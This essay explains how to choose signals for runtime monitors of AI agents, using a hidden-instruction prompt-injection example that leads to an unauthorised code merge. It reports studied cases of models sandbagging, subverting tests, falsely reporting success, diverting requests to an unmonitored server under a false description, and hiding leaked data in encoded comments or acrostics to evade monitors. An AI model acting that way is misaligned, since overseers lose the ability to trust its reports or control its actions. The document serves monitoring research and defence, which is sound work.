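# Choosing signals for runtime monitoring of AI models, and the limits set by hidden common causes

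## What a runtime monitor must predict, and the causal terms for describing it

A runtime monitor is a procedure that uses signals from an AI system, while the system is working, to decide whether to raise an alarm. Developers need monitors because tests before release cannot cover every situation. Language models also increasingly act as agents that run commands, edit files and send messages for hours at a stretch, so a harmful action can take effect before anyone has read about it. A monitor could use the task, the model's written reasoning, its actions, the records of the machines it runs on and the numbers inside the model. But every signal takes resources to collect, many are redundant, and some can mislead.

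The designer therefore has to choose signals and decide when they are enough. Statistics has a precise answer, based on a graph of the harm's causes and an assumption about that graph called the Markov condition. A known weakness of this answer is that a set of signals can look complete but leave out information that matters if something the monitor does not observe influences both a signal and the harm.

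### What a monitor reads, returns and sets off

A monitor's target, Y, is the event or state it exists to detect or predict. A signal is any quantity the monitor can read when it must decide. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with an autonomous plane approaching a runway that has vehicles on it. The target is a breach of the minimum distance between the plane and the vehicles. The signals are noisy camera readings, because the monitor cannot access the vehicles' true positions. The monitor estimates the probability of a breach during the landing and raises an alarm if that probability passes a threshold.

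In their formal version a monitor is a function from a sequence of observations to a number between 0 and 1. If errors count by their square, the best possible monitor returns the expected risk given what it has observed. For a target that either happens or does not, this is

Pr(Y = 1 | signals),

which one can read as the share of bad endings among all the situations that would have looked the same to the monitor. A further signal can improve an ideal monitor only by changing this number in some situations. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) reduces the output to a sequence of zeros and ones, where a one raises the alarm and each entry may depend only on observations up to that time.

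Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, distinguishes monitors that only observe an operation from monitors that hold it back until they return a verdict. Only the second kind can prevent the operation. Ferrando lists possible reactions to an alarm, including blocking, pausing or replacing the operation, asking for approval, escalating to a person, aborting the task, and compensating for damage afterwards. The reaction affects how often alarms need to be correct. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) replays the recorded steps of a coding agent through a simple rule-based monitor. At a strict setting, every alarm was correct but the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures, which suits an automatic reset of the agent. At a looser setting, it caught 85.2% of failures and 86.4% of its alarms were correct, which is good enough for alerting a human operator.

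Two monitors in current use rely on very different signals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's riskier tool calls (commands the agent issues to programs outside itself) before they run. The classifier reads the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow a call, and removes tool outputs because hostile text tends to enter through them. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system brings in a person. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026. It had already given the classifier more information, including whether the repository about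 to receive code is public and what uncommitted work a command might discard.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the agent's trajectory, the full sequence of its steps so far. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI built it after finding that steps that each look acceptable can add up to an outcome nobody would have approved.

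### The pull-request example

One incident in OpenAI's account resembles the example used from here on. A model working on a public benchmark had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat program. The benchmark's own instructions asked for a pull request on GitHub, and the model wrongly followed those and opened one. A pull request is a proposal to change a shared body of code, and merging it makes the change part of that code.

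Suppose, then, that a coding agent reviews pull requests for a software team and can merge them. The target is an unauthorised merge: Y = 1 if the agent merges a change that it had no authority to merge, and Y = 0 otherwise. The designer of the monitor has five candidate signals:

- the task text, together with what the agent's tools have returned, such as test results (but not the contents of files the agent opens);
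- the reasoning text, or chain of thought, that the model writes before it acts;
- the tool calls;
- the score of an activation probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text;
- the system logs.

One of the files the agent opened contains an instruction to merge a particular change, and the monitor does not receive that file. The instruction, H, influences both what the agent writes and what it does, so it is a hidden common cause, or in the older statistical term, an unobserved confounder. Anthropic's classifier also never receives the contents of files the agent has read.

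### Target, moment of decision and alarm unit

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that a claim about a monitor means little until eight things are specified: the monitor's target, its timing, the unit on which an alarm has a cost, observability (the information available to a rival monitor without access to activations), identity (which items must not appear in both the training and the test data), the features and computing power the rival may use, the calibration of the threshold, and cost. Target, timing and unit must be settled before choosing signals, because changing any of them can change which signals are worth using.

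"Unauthorised merge" could mean an attempted merge or a completed one. Ferrando treats these as different observations, because a request that the system rejects belongs in the audit record and has no effect on the world. If the code server refuses most merges from the agent's account, the reasoning text may predict attempts very well, while the server's permission settings determine which ones succeed. In the example, Y means a completed merge, assuming no alarm intervenes. Without that assumption, a monitor that blocked every bad merge would have no completed bad merges to predict, and all its alarms would look false in the data it collected.

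The signals available to a monitor depend on when it must decide. A log entry recording the merge identifies Y perfectly but comes too late to stop it. Anthropic withholds file contents from its classifier, arguing that a call which sends secret keys to an outside address violates the user's intent whatever prompted it. That is a fair argument when the monitor can see the call itself, because the cause hardly matters once the call and the user's wishes are known. Anthropic acknowledges, though, that if a call names a job the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. A monitor that must warn earlier has no finished action to judge, and in that case the hidden instruction carries information that the visible signals may lack. The example uses this harder case. The monitor decides after the agent has reviewed the pull request and made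 its preparatory calls, but before it issues the merge.

The alarm unit is the task, request or trajectory on which the operator counts one alarm and pays for it. It matters because of the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases on which the monitor raises an alarm. For a score and a threshold t,

false-alarm rate = Pr(score > t | Y = 0),

or how often nothing is wrong and the alarm goes off anyway. If each harmless check has a false-alarm rate p and a unit contains n independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in the unit is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gao works this out for p = 5%: with ten checks the rate per unit is about 40%, with twenty about 64%. When the checks are not independent, the per-check rate does not even determine the per-unit rate, which can lie anywhere from p up to np (or 1, if np is larger).

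Anthropic reports that its classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls. If those errors were independent, a session in which the classifier checks 200 harmless calls would contain at least one false block about 55% of the time. This is acceptable for Anthropic because the agent only has to retry once after a false block, but it would be too often if the monitor called in an engineer each time. In the pull-request example, the unit is one pull request, however many steps the agent takes.

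Researchers often summarise a monitor without fixing a threshold at all, by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ and S⁻ are the scores of a harmful and a harmless case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Say that two unauthorised merges score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless reviews score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs, the harmful case has the higher score in five, so the AUROC is 0.83. With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor catches one of the two bad merges and raises a false alarm on one review in three.

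The two measures can differ widely. In one of Gao's tests, a probe on a tool-using agent reached an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts. The test also measured detection over cases of up to ten attempts each. With a threshold chosen to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. That sample fell just short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance, and it comes from one model and one kind of attack. The result is therefore weak evidence about probes in general, but it shows that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a particular alarm will catch unsafe cases.

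### Future events and hidden states

An unauthorised merge is a future event at the moment of decision, and soon afterwards anyone can check whether it happened. Other monitors target a state that already exists inside the system and that nobody observes directly. The standard example is an intention to deceive, which for monitoring purposes means a state of the model that steers its output towards misleading the user. Gao's list of target types includes both future behaviour and causal states, along with properties of the input and of the finished output.

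A team can go back through a year of pull requests and label the unauthorised merges, but it cannot label intentions this way. *Back to Basics* (2026), which studies agents that may be pursuing a hidden objective, defines its target as a hidden label for whether the agent pursued a malicious side task alongside the user's task. Researchers who plant the side task know the label. In ordinary use the label is unavailable, so the team uses proxies such as a confession in the reasoning text or a later harmful act, each of which is a different variable from the intention.

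A hidden state may also have no effect on anything the monitor can read. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) give a minimal formal example in which a secret event may occur once during a run and the observations are the same either way. In the notes, the monitor returns "true" only if its observations rule out every alternative. The observations in this example can never do that, however the monitor processes them.

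Gao argues that predicting behaviour well from activations does not establish hidden intent, and that renaming the target after the experiment does not strengthen the evidence. The agent in the example might make an unauthorised merge because it misread the team's rules, without any deception, and a probe that predicts such merges might flag it just as well.

### Drawing the example as a causal graph

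A causal graph shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from one variable to another when the first is a direct cause of the second, meaning that it influences the second by some route that does not pass through the other variables in the graph. The arrows may not form a loop. Tool returns could create a loop, because calls produce returns and returns prompt new calls, so the graph covers only a single turn of the agent. Task stands for the task text and the returns of earlier turns, and Calls stands for the calls that follow the reasoning in this turn. The probe takes its measurement after the agent has finished reading and before it starts to write.

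| Variable | Direct causes | Reason for the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Task | none in the drawing | the team sets it |
| H (hidden instruction) | none in the drawing | somebody wrote it into a file |
| Reasoning | Task, H | the agent has read both |
| Probe | Task, H | activations depend on everything the agent has read |
| Calls | Reasoning | the preparatory calls carry out the plan in the text |
| Logs | Calls | the logs record the calls |
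| Y (unauthorised merge) | Task, H, Reasoning, Calls | Task settles what the team has authorised; the rest push towards or away from merging |

The simple graph is enough to define the causal terms, but a graph of a real agent would need more arrows. For example, the agent's calls can depend on a file in ways that don't appear in its reasoning text.

A path is any route along the arrows, regardless of their direction. Three consecutive variables on a path can be arranged in three ways. Reasoning → Calls → Logs is a chain. Probe ← H → Y is a fork, with H as the common cause of the probe score and the merge. Task → Reasoning ← H is a collider, because Reasoning is a common effect of Task and H.

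In a chain or a fork, the two outer variables are informative about each other until the middle variable is known. For example, suspicious reasoning makes suspicious log entries more likely, but once a monitor has the list of calls, the reasoning adds no information about the logs. In a collider, two unrelated causes become informative about each other once their common effect is known. The team's task and the hidden instruction both influence the reasoning but are unrelated, so a monitor that reads only the task text learns nothing about the instruction. If the monitor also reads the reasoning and finds a plan to merge a change that the task never mentioned, the plan must have come from something other than the task.

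The exact rule is called d-separation. *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2018) states it along with most of the other definitions needed here. Let Z be a set of variables whose values are known. Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no direct or indirect effects in Z. A path that Z does not block is open. Z d-separates two variables when it blocks every path between them.

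That is a statement about a drawing. Its counterpart in data is conditional independence. A signal S and the target Y are conditionally independent given Z if

Pr(S, Y | Z) = Pr(S | Z) · Pr(Y | Z),

so that for someone who has Z, learning S does not change the odds of Y.

### The Markov condition and the Markov blanket

The Markov condition connects the graph with the data by assuming that, once a variable's direct causes are known, it is independent of every other variable except its direct and indirect effects. Logs has one direct cause, Calls, and no effects. So, given the calls, the logs are independent of everything else in the graph, including Y, and a monitor that reads the calls gains nothing from the logs. If the logs also recorded activity that the agent's calls did not reveal, the graph would be missing an arrow and this conclusion would not hold.

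Under the Markov condition, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes:

Pr(Task) · Pr(H) · Pr(Reasoning | Task, H) · Pr(Probe | Task, H) · Pr(Calls | Reasoning) · Pr(Logs | Calls) · Pr(Y | Task, H, Reasoning, Calls).

Each variable, in other words, needs to "consult" only its own causes.

A Markov blanket of the target is a set of variables that makes the target independent of all the other variables in the graph. The smallest such set is a Markov boundary. (Yu and colleagues use "blanket" for the smallest set.) The boundary consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In Yu and colleagues' example, the boundary of lung cancer contains smoking and genetics as causes, coughing and fatigue as effects, and allergy. Allergy neither causes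 lung cancer nor results from it, but it is included because it also causes coughing. A doctor who knows that a patient has an allergy will treat a cough as weaker evidence of lung cancer.

The two kinds of target also differ here, so a designer who switches from one to the other should expect to need different signals. Everything the monitor reads precedes the merge, so no signal can be an effect of Y, and the boundary of Y contains only its direct causes: Task, H, Reasoning and Calls. An intention to deceive is like the cancer in that it already exists and has symptoms, perhaps in the reasoning text and in the activations behind the probe score. The useful signals for detecting it include those symptoms and whatever else might produce them. A task that requires confidentiality can lead an honest agent to write guarded prose, so the task text plays the role of the allergy.

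### How much a signal adds

Independence is a yes-or-no matter, and a designer also wants to know how much a signal is worth. Conditional mutual information measures how much one variable tells about another once a third is known:

I(S; Y | Z) = Σ Pr(s, y, z) · log [ Pr(s, y | z) / ( Pr(s | z) · Pr(y | z) ) ],

with the sum running over all values s, y and z. The fraction compares how often S and Y actually occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated given Z. The result is never negative, and it is zero exactly when S and Y are conditionally independent given Z.

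Suppose a group of pull requests have similar task text, reasoning and calls, but the probe score is high in half of them and low in the other half. Unauthorised merges follow in 30% of the high-scoring cases and 10% of the low-scoring ones. Without the probe score, the uncertainty about Y in this group is 0.722 bits (the entropy of a 20% chance). With the score, it averages 0.675 bits. The gain of about 0.047 bits is small, even though the risk is three times as high in the high-scoring cases.

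We can use this measure to define two kinds of sufficiency. A set of signals is sufficient among the candidates when, once the set is known, no other measured signal would improve the prediction of the target. It is fully sufficient when nothing else knowable at that moment, measured or not, would improve the prediction. In the example, Task, Reasoning, Calls and Probe are together sufficient among the candidates, because the only other candidate is Logs and I(Logs; Y | Task, Reasoning, Calls, Probe) = 0. They are not fully sufficient, because H has a direct arrow into Y.

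Inferring the graph from data requires two more assumptions. One is faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the structure of the graph. It fails when influences cancel. If the hidden instruction made the agent more likely to merge, but also prompted extra checks that made merging less likely by exactly the same amount, H and Y would appear unrelated in the data even though arrows connect them. Exact cancellation is presumably rare, but near-cancellation looks much the same in a modest sample.

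Causal sufficiency is the assumption that every common cause of two measured variables is itself measured. Despite its name, it applies to the whole collection of measured variables and does not mean that any chosen set of signals is enough. The pull-request example violates this assumption. The team measures the five signals and eventually Y, but not the instruction in the file, which influences Reasoning, Probe and Y.

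## External signals such as inputs, reasoning text, actions and logs

External signals are signals a team can collect without examining the neural network's internals. In the pull-request example, they are all the candidates except the activation probe, plus the agent's final answer. A signal's usefulness depends largely on how much it shows of the hidden instruction's influence and on whether it arrives before the merge.

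### What each signal offers before the merge

The task text exists before the agent starts and is easy to collect. A monitor needs it to judge whether an agent had authority to act, because one task may permit a merge that another forbids. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a related problem in tests of whether agents get consent before acting. A monitor that saw only the inputs and the reasoning was sometimes wrong because the user had given approval in a later message that it did not receive.

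Tool returns, which arrive after each call, contain much of what the agent learns during a task, including hostile instructions. OpenAI's production monitor for Astra reads them, unlike Anthropic's classifier. If the team in the example sent the monitor every file the agent opened, the monitor could use the hidden instruction as a signal. But it would have far more text to process, and the instruction might influence the monitor too. Even with complete inputs, a monitor can only identify a risk, because the same model, restarted from the same point in a conversation, may act differently.

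Reasoning text appears before the action it leads to, and it sometimes names a cause that the monitor was not shown. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent writing that it is transferring money because a website told it to. That sentence would reveal the instruction to a monitor with no access to the website.

People other than a model's developer may not be able to see its full reasoning text. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, had to leave out the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and the Claude 4 series because their interfaces returned only summaries of the reasoning. Reasoning text can also cause false alarms, since models write down plans they later drop. In one of OpenAI's coding tests, the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, looked suspicious to the monitor partly because it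 contained hacks the model had tried and then reverted.

A tool call shows exactly what the agent is about to do, and a system that holds calls back can check them before they run, though this adds some delay. Calls are less informative when the harm lies in the reason for an action. OpenAI's example is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. From its actions alone, a model that sandbags on safety research looks much like one that lacks the ability. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be recognizable from the calls. The merge itself might be as easy to recognize, but the monitor in the example has only the preparatory calls, which may look like an ordinary review.

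The final answer usually comes after the merge, so it is mainly useful for audits. Including it can also make a real monitor perform worse, although an ideal monitor would never do worse with more information. While monitoring training runs, Guan and colleagues found a few cases in which text in the agent's final response fooled their monitors, apparently because the model had learned to write it for the system that scored its answers.

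The last group of signals consists of records from the system around the agent, such as changed files, stored memory, network traffic and messages between agents. The monitor can use records from earlier turns when it makes a decision, but an action is always recorded after it happens. These records are most valuable when the agent's calls are vague. For example, a single call may run a script, and even a full list of calls would not show which files the script changed or which machines it contacted, while the records would.

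In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, the agent works among reconstructed copies of the company's services with orders to carry out a secret side task, such as disabling monitoring. A program then inspects the state of the services to determine whether the agent succeeded. In one run, Astra sent model requests to an unmonitored server while continuing legitimate benchmark work, and described the change as a permitted test. A monitor that had the whole transcript except the secret orders did not flag it. A record of where the requests went would have shown the diversion regardless of how Astra described it.

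Memory and messages can also contain causes of a model's behaviour. Guan and colleagues placed details such as a user's gender in the stored memory but not in the prompt, and tested whether the model's recommendations changed. In one OpenAI test, the agent may come across a message board containing unauthorised instructions. However, somebody has to build and store such records, and they may expose private data. There is also little evidence on how much they add to monitoring. The monitor comparisons by Guan and colleagues and in OpenAI's system card do not score file, network or message records separately.

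### How the OpenAI suite tests a monitor

Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions. It depends on both the agent and the monitor. For example, reasoning in French may contain everything relevant but be useless to a monitor that cannot process French. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports 13 evaluations in 24 environments for Guan and colleagues' suite. The evaluations come in three types.

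In an intervention evaluation, researchers run the same question with and without a change, such as a hint that a Stanford professor favours answer D. The monitor must tell whether the change influenced the agent. Process evaluations use problems with only a few known solution paths. For a physics question about the speed of a muon, for example, experts listed three routes and the theorems each one needs. If the agent answers correctly, it almost certainly took one of these routes, and the monitor should find evidence of that. Outcome-property evaluations use behaviour that researchers can label directly. If a coding task is impossible and the agent's code passes the tests anyway, the agent must have subverted the tests.

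The score, called g-mean², is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate,

where the true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is one minus the false-alarm rate. A coin toss scores 0.25 and a monitor that always raises the alarm scores 0. The score does not depend on how common the behaviour is, so it allows comparisons between models that misbehave at different rates.

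Intervention evaluations need an adjustment, because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Let X = 1 if the hint is present and B = 1 if the agent gives the hinted answer. Assuming the hint makes that answer more likely, the share of hinted answers that must be due to the hint is at least

[Pr(B = 1 | X = 1) − Pr(B = 1 | X = 0)] / Pr(B = 1 | X = 1).

Suppose an agent guesses among four options without the hint, so it gives the hinted answer 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint in 80% of cases and guesses in the rest, so it gives the hinted answer 85% of the time. The formula puts the minimum share of these answers caused by the hint at 0.60/0.85, or about 71%, but the actual share is 0.80/0.85, or about 94%. Guan and colleagues give a monitor full marks for sensitivity once it flags the minimum share, even though in this case it could miss a quarter of the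 influenced answers. Later work, including *Learning to Be Monitored*, instead derives upper and lower bounds on the recall.

The original method also had trouble with small effects. It kept every question on which the hint appeared to have a positive effect, but about half of noisy estimates will be positive even when there is no real effect. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* by using 18 of the 30 samples in each condition to decide whether to keep a question and the other 12 to score the monitor. After the correction, an apparent fall in the monitorability of sandbagging during one training run turned out to be noise.

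### Actions, reasoning and full access compared

In its main comparison, *Monitoring Monitorability* tests the same monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, with three sets of material. The action-only version receives tool calls, tool responses and the final answer. The reasoning-only version receives the reasoning text but none of these. The third version receives the whole trajectory.

Guan and colleagues plot the results against the length of the reasoning rather than giving a single figure for each version. Monitors given only the actions had middling scores. Those given only the reasoning did significantly better at every level of reasoning effort, and those given everything did better still. Scores generally rose as agents wrote longer reasoning, with exceptions on some topics. For example, OpenAI reports very low monitorability on a test of sycophancy, where the agent judges personal disputes and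 may side with the user.

For the pull-request monitor, the type of evaluation matters as much as the ranking. In the intervention evaluations, the researchers tell the monitor which hint to look for and that the agent received it, even when the agent did not, so that the two conditions differ only in the agent's output. The results therefore concern influences that the monitor has been told to look for, and a team that doesn't know about a planted instruction can't give its monitor that information.

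A closer match is the outcome-property test in which an agent working on OpenAI's code is instructed to commit sabotage. The researchers remove those instructions from the monitor's copy and ask it only to look for credible signs of sabotage. Across the outcome-property tests, monitors that saw the reasoning or the full trajectory caught a high share of the misbehaviour on average. Most of the misses the researchers examined seemed to come from wrong labels. So for those models, the visible text usually showed enough of a hidden instruction's influence to expose it.

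That is encouraging, but the false-alarm results are weaker. Several of these tests had low true negative rates, though Guan and colleagues did not set thresholds on ordinary traffic, where they expect fewer false alarms. Genuine misses occurred in a test where tools fail or essential information is missing and the agent falsely reports success. Such a report probably takes no reasoning, so the agent need not write any down.

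A developer can get more informative text by using more computing power. A smaller model that reasons at length can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation overall. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". The developer can also ask the agent follow-up questions, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", and give the monitor the new reasoning. In preliminary tests this improved monitoring, but by less when the monitor received only the agent's reply.

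### Influences that answers leave out

Some teams can read a model's answers but not its reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) measured what these teams miss. He gave 12 open-weight reasoning models (whose parameters are public) 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hints, including a professor's opinion and supposedly leaked information. In 10,506 responses, the model chose the wrong answer the hint pointed to. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint.

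| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The 55.4% is a share of all influenced responses. Among the 9,222 whose reasoning mentioned the hint, 63% left it out of the answer. The hint appeared in the answer but not the reasoning in just 48 cases, so a monitor that already has the reasoning gains almost nothing on this measure from the answer.

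The averages conceal wide differences between models and between types of hint. The share of reasoning-only mentions ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and none of the 819 influenced answers from GPT-OSS-120B contained a keyword. Models that followed the professor's hint mentioned the professor in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time, whereas 62.7% of the responses that followed the unethical hint mentioned it only in the reasoning. A team that tested its monitor on only one model or one type of influence could therefore get very different results depending on which it chose.

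Keyword matching is imprecise. A model may acknowledge a hint in other words, and common words on Young's list, such as "source" and "pattern", can appear by chance, more often in long reasoning than in a short answer. Young also counts a response as influenced whenever the model picks the hinted wrong answer, even if it would have made the same mistake without the hint, so some of the 11.8% may be ordinary errors with nothing to acknowledge. The rest should concern a designer because the hint changed the model's behaviour without being mentioned in the text.

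### Readers that miss what the text contains

A monitor may also fail even when the text it reads is informative. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, to encourage methods that go beyond having one language model read another's reasoning. They compared GPT-5.2 monitors with probes on the monitored model's activations and with a simple classifier based on weighted word frequencies. They also tested every method on data unlike the examples used to prepare it. On six of the nine tasks, the best method that was not a language model beat the best GPT-5.2 monitor.

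One task is to predict whether the model Qwen3-32B is about to stop reasoning. The researchers cut its reasoning off partway and generated 50 continuations. They labelled a case positive if at least 45 of these ended between 20 and 60 tokens later (a token is a word or part of one), and negative if at least 45 went on for more than 200. Long texts are usually near their end, so they balanced the two groups by length to prevent a method from succeeding on length alone. On unfamiliar data, every type of probe had an AUROC above 0.90. GPT-5.2 scored below chance on g-mean², largely because it predicted an imminent stop in 93% to 100% of cases, although only half were positive.

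Another task uses Gemma 3 27B, which tends towards self-deprecation. A user keeps telling the model that its answer is wrong, and the monitor must predict whether the model's next response will use a command that supposedly deletes it. The trained methods had a large advantage here too. On a task about unusual answers, most methods stayed close to chance, which could mean that the signal is subtle or almost absent.

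These results do not show how often language-model readers fail, because Ivanova and colleagues looked for tasks on which such readers do badly. They used one model at medium effort with a few prompts, and the competing methods had training data for each task. Still, the word-frequency classifier used only the reasoning text, so where it beat GPT-5.2, the text contained information that GPT-5.2 did not extract. A team may want to try a second reader on its existing signals before adding another signal.

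### The case for reasoning text and its fragility

Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, give two reasons to expect reasoning text to be informative. The first, necessity, comes from the structure of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. As a Transformer processes each token, information moves from earlier layers to later ones, and it can return to earlier layers only through the text the model has written. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through that text. If serious harms require long planning, some of the planning has to appear there, and models trained on human language tend to write it in a form people can follow.

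The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often reason in writing when they don't need to. This is a weaker basis for a monitor, because training or circumstances could remove the habit without making the model less capable. Even when a model needs to reason in writing, a monitor can miss things, because the part it has to write may look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the activations. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning. An unauthorised merge takes a single command, so a monitor in the example would rely mostly on propensity.

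The position paper also describes how the property could disappear. Heavy training on outcomes may let the text drift from readable language. A developer may reward reasoning that is short or inoffensive. Training on the final answers can also affect the reasoning indirectly, since the same parameters produce both. New architectures may let models do more of their reasoning internally.

Guan and colleagues rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its reasoning shrank, eventually to filler words such as "Weasel", and its monitorability fell sharply. When they penalised only three specific topics in the reasoning, monitorability declined slightly in one of 13 evaluations. In two ordinary large training runs, monitorability rose early and then mostly held steady. This suggested that standard training was safe at that scale, though they cautioned against concluding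 much from two runs.

Guan and colleagues argue that a monitor doesn't need a full account of the model's computation, in response to the common objection that reasoning text does not describe it faithfully. For example, an agent that multiplies large numbers may not write that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can supply this step can still follow the work. The relevant quantity for choosing signals is the conditional mutual information I(Reasoning; Y | Task, Calls), which can be high even for an incomplete text if the omitted parts are not the ones that predict the harm.

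### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the decrease comes from shorter reasoning, which is sometimes nearly empty. When OpenAI compares texts of equal length, the gap largely disappears in several tests but remains in others. In one test where it remains, a patient's own diagnosis shifts Astra's medical conclusions, while the reasoning gives what looks like an independent justification. Even a careful monitor would have trouble detecting that influence from the reasoning.

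Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, while monitors that saw the full context generally did worse on Astra. Part of the gain with actions alone is real, because Astra's final answers more often cite the hint or opinion that influenced them. Another part comes from how the models happened to hide information in one test. Both leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler devices such as acrostics.

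Necessity has weakened as well, since Astra can do many more tasks without any written reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can do this way may have grown about tenfold. Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI measures this control by giving a model instructions about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. However, control is only a rough warning sign. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared it with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depends on the instruction and the evaluation.

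In OpenAI's ordinary tests, reasoning is still a better signal than actions. But when OpenAI instructs a model to commit sabotage and hide it, monitors with access to the actions do significantly better than monitors with only the reasoning. Astra almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that had the full trajectory, but it had some success against the production system, which did not always give the case the priority that pages the security team. A designer who expects concealment should therefore keep monitoring tool calls, even if dropping them would save money and the reasoning predicts harm better on average.

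OpenAI considers the release justified because Astra appears to misbehave less than Sol. In a simulation with 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned and 73 of Sol's. But Astra would also receive fewer flags if its misbehaviour were just harder to detect, so these counts alone can't show that it behaves better. Tests that check the state of the environment directly are better evidence.

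The cause of the decline is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more reasoning without text. Several safety experts told the magazine they mainly worried about the precedent for other companies. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain why control increased during training.

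Davies and Bearman also report that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning remains legible. They want developers to publish, among other things, how much better a monitor performs with access to the reasoning than with access to actions alone. A team would need that figure again for each new model, since signals chosen for Sol could be a poor choice for Astra.

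For the pull-request monitor, the external signals compare as follows.

| Signal | Timing | Coverage | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task text | Before the agent starts | What the team has authorised | Instructions from other sources; which course the agent will take |
| Tool returns | After each call | New information, including some hostile text | Anything the team withholds, such as the opened file |
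| Reasoning text | Before the call it leads to | Plans and reasons, sometimes including a hidden cause | Influences the model does not write down; short or controlled reasoning |
| Tool calls | Before execution, if the system holds them | The exact action requested | Motives; effects of scripts; the merge itself, at the moment of decision |
| Final answer | Usually after the merge | What the agent tells the user | Most influences on the agent's choice; false reports |
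| File and network records | After the action; earlier turns are available | Effects that the calls do not spell out | Intentions and actions still to come |
| Memory and agent messages | Before or during the task, if the team collects them | Causes outside the prompt | Channels the team does not record |

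## Internal signals read from a model's activations

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each add something to it. The values after a given layer are the model's activations at that token. They can depend only on that token and the tokens before it. Once the agent in the pull-request example opens the file with the hidden instruction, all its later activations can contain information about the instruction. A probe could detect that information before the agent writes anything in response, even though the monitor never receives the file.

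### How a probe produces a score

The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the activation vector h from one layer at one token and computes

score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A probe multiplies each number in the activation vector h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. For example, if h = (2, −1), the weights are w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. A real probe may have thousands of weights, but that is far fewer than the model has. Because the model has already computed h, running the probe takes very little extra computation.

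To train a probe, a team records activations from past runs, labels each run, and adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until harmful runs score high and harmless ones score low. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would refuse a harmful request or comply with it. They cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence, had the model answer from that point, and used an automatic judge to label the answer safe or unsafe. They took the last layer's activation at the final token of the sentence and reduced it to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The probe was a logistic regression on those numbers.

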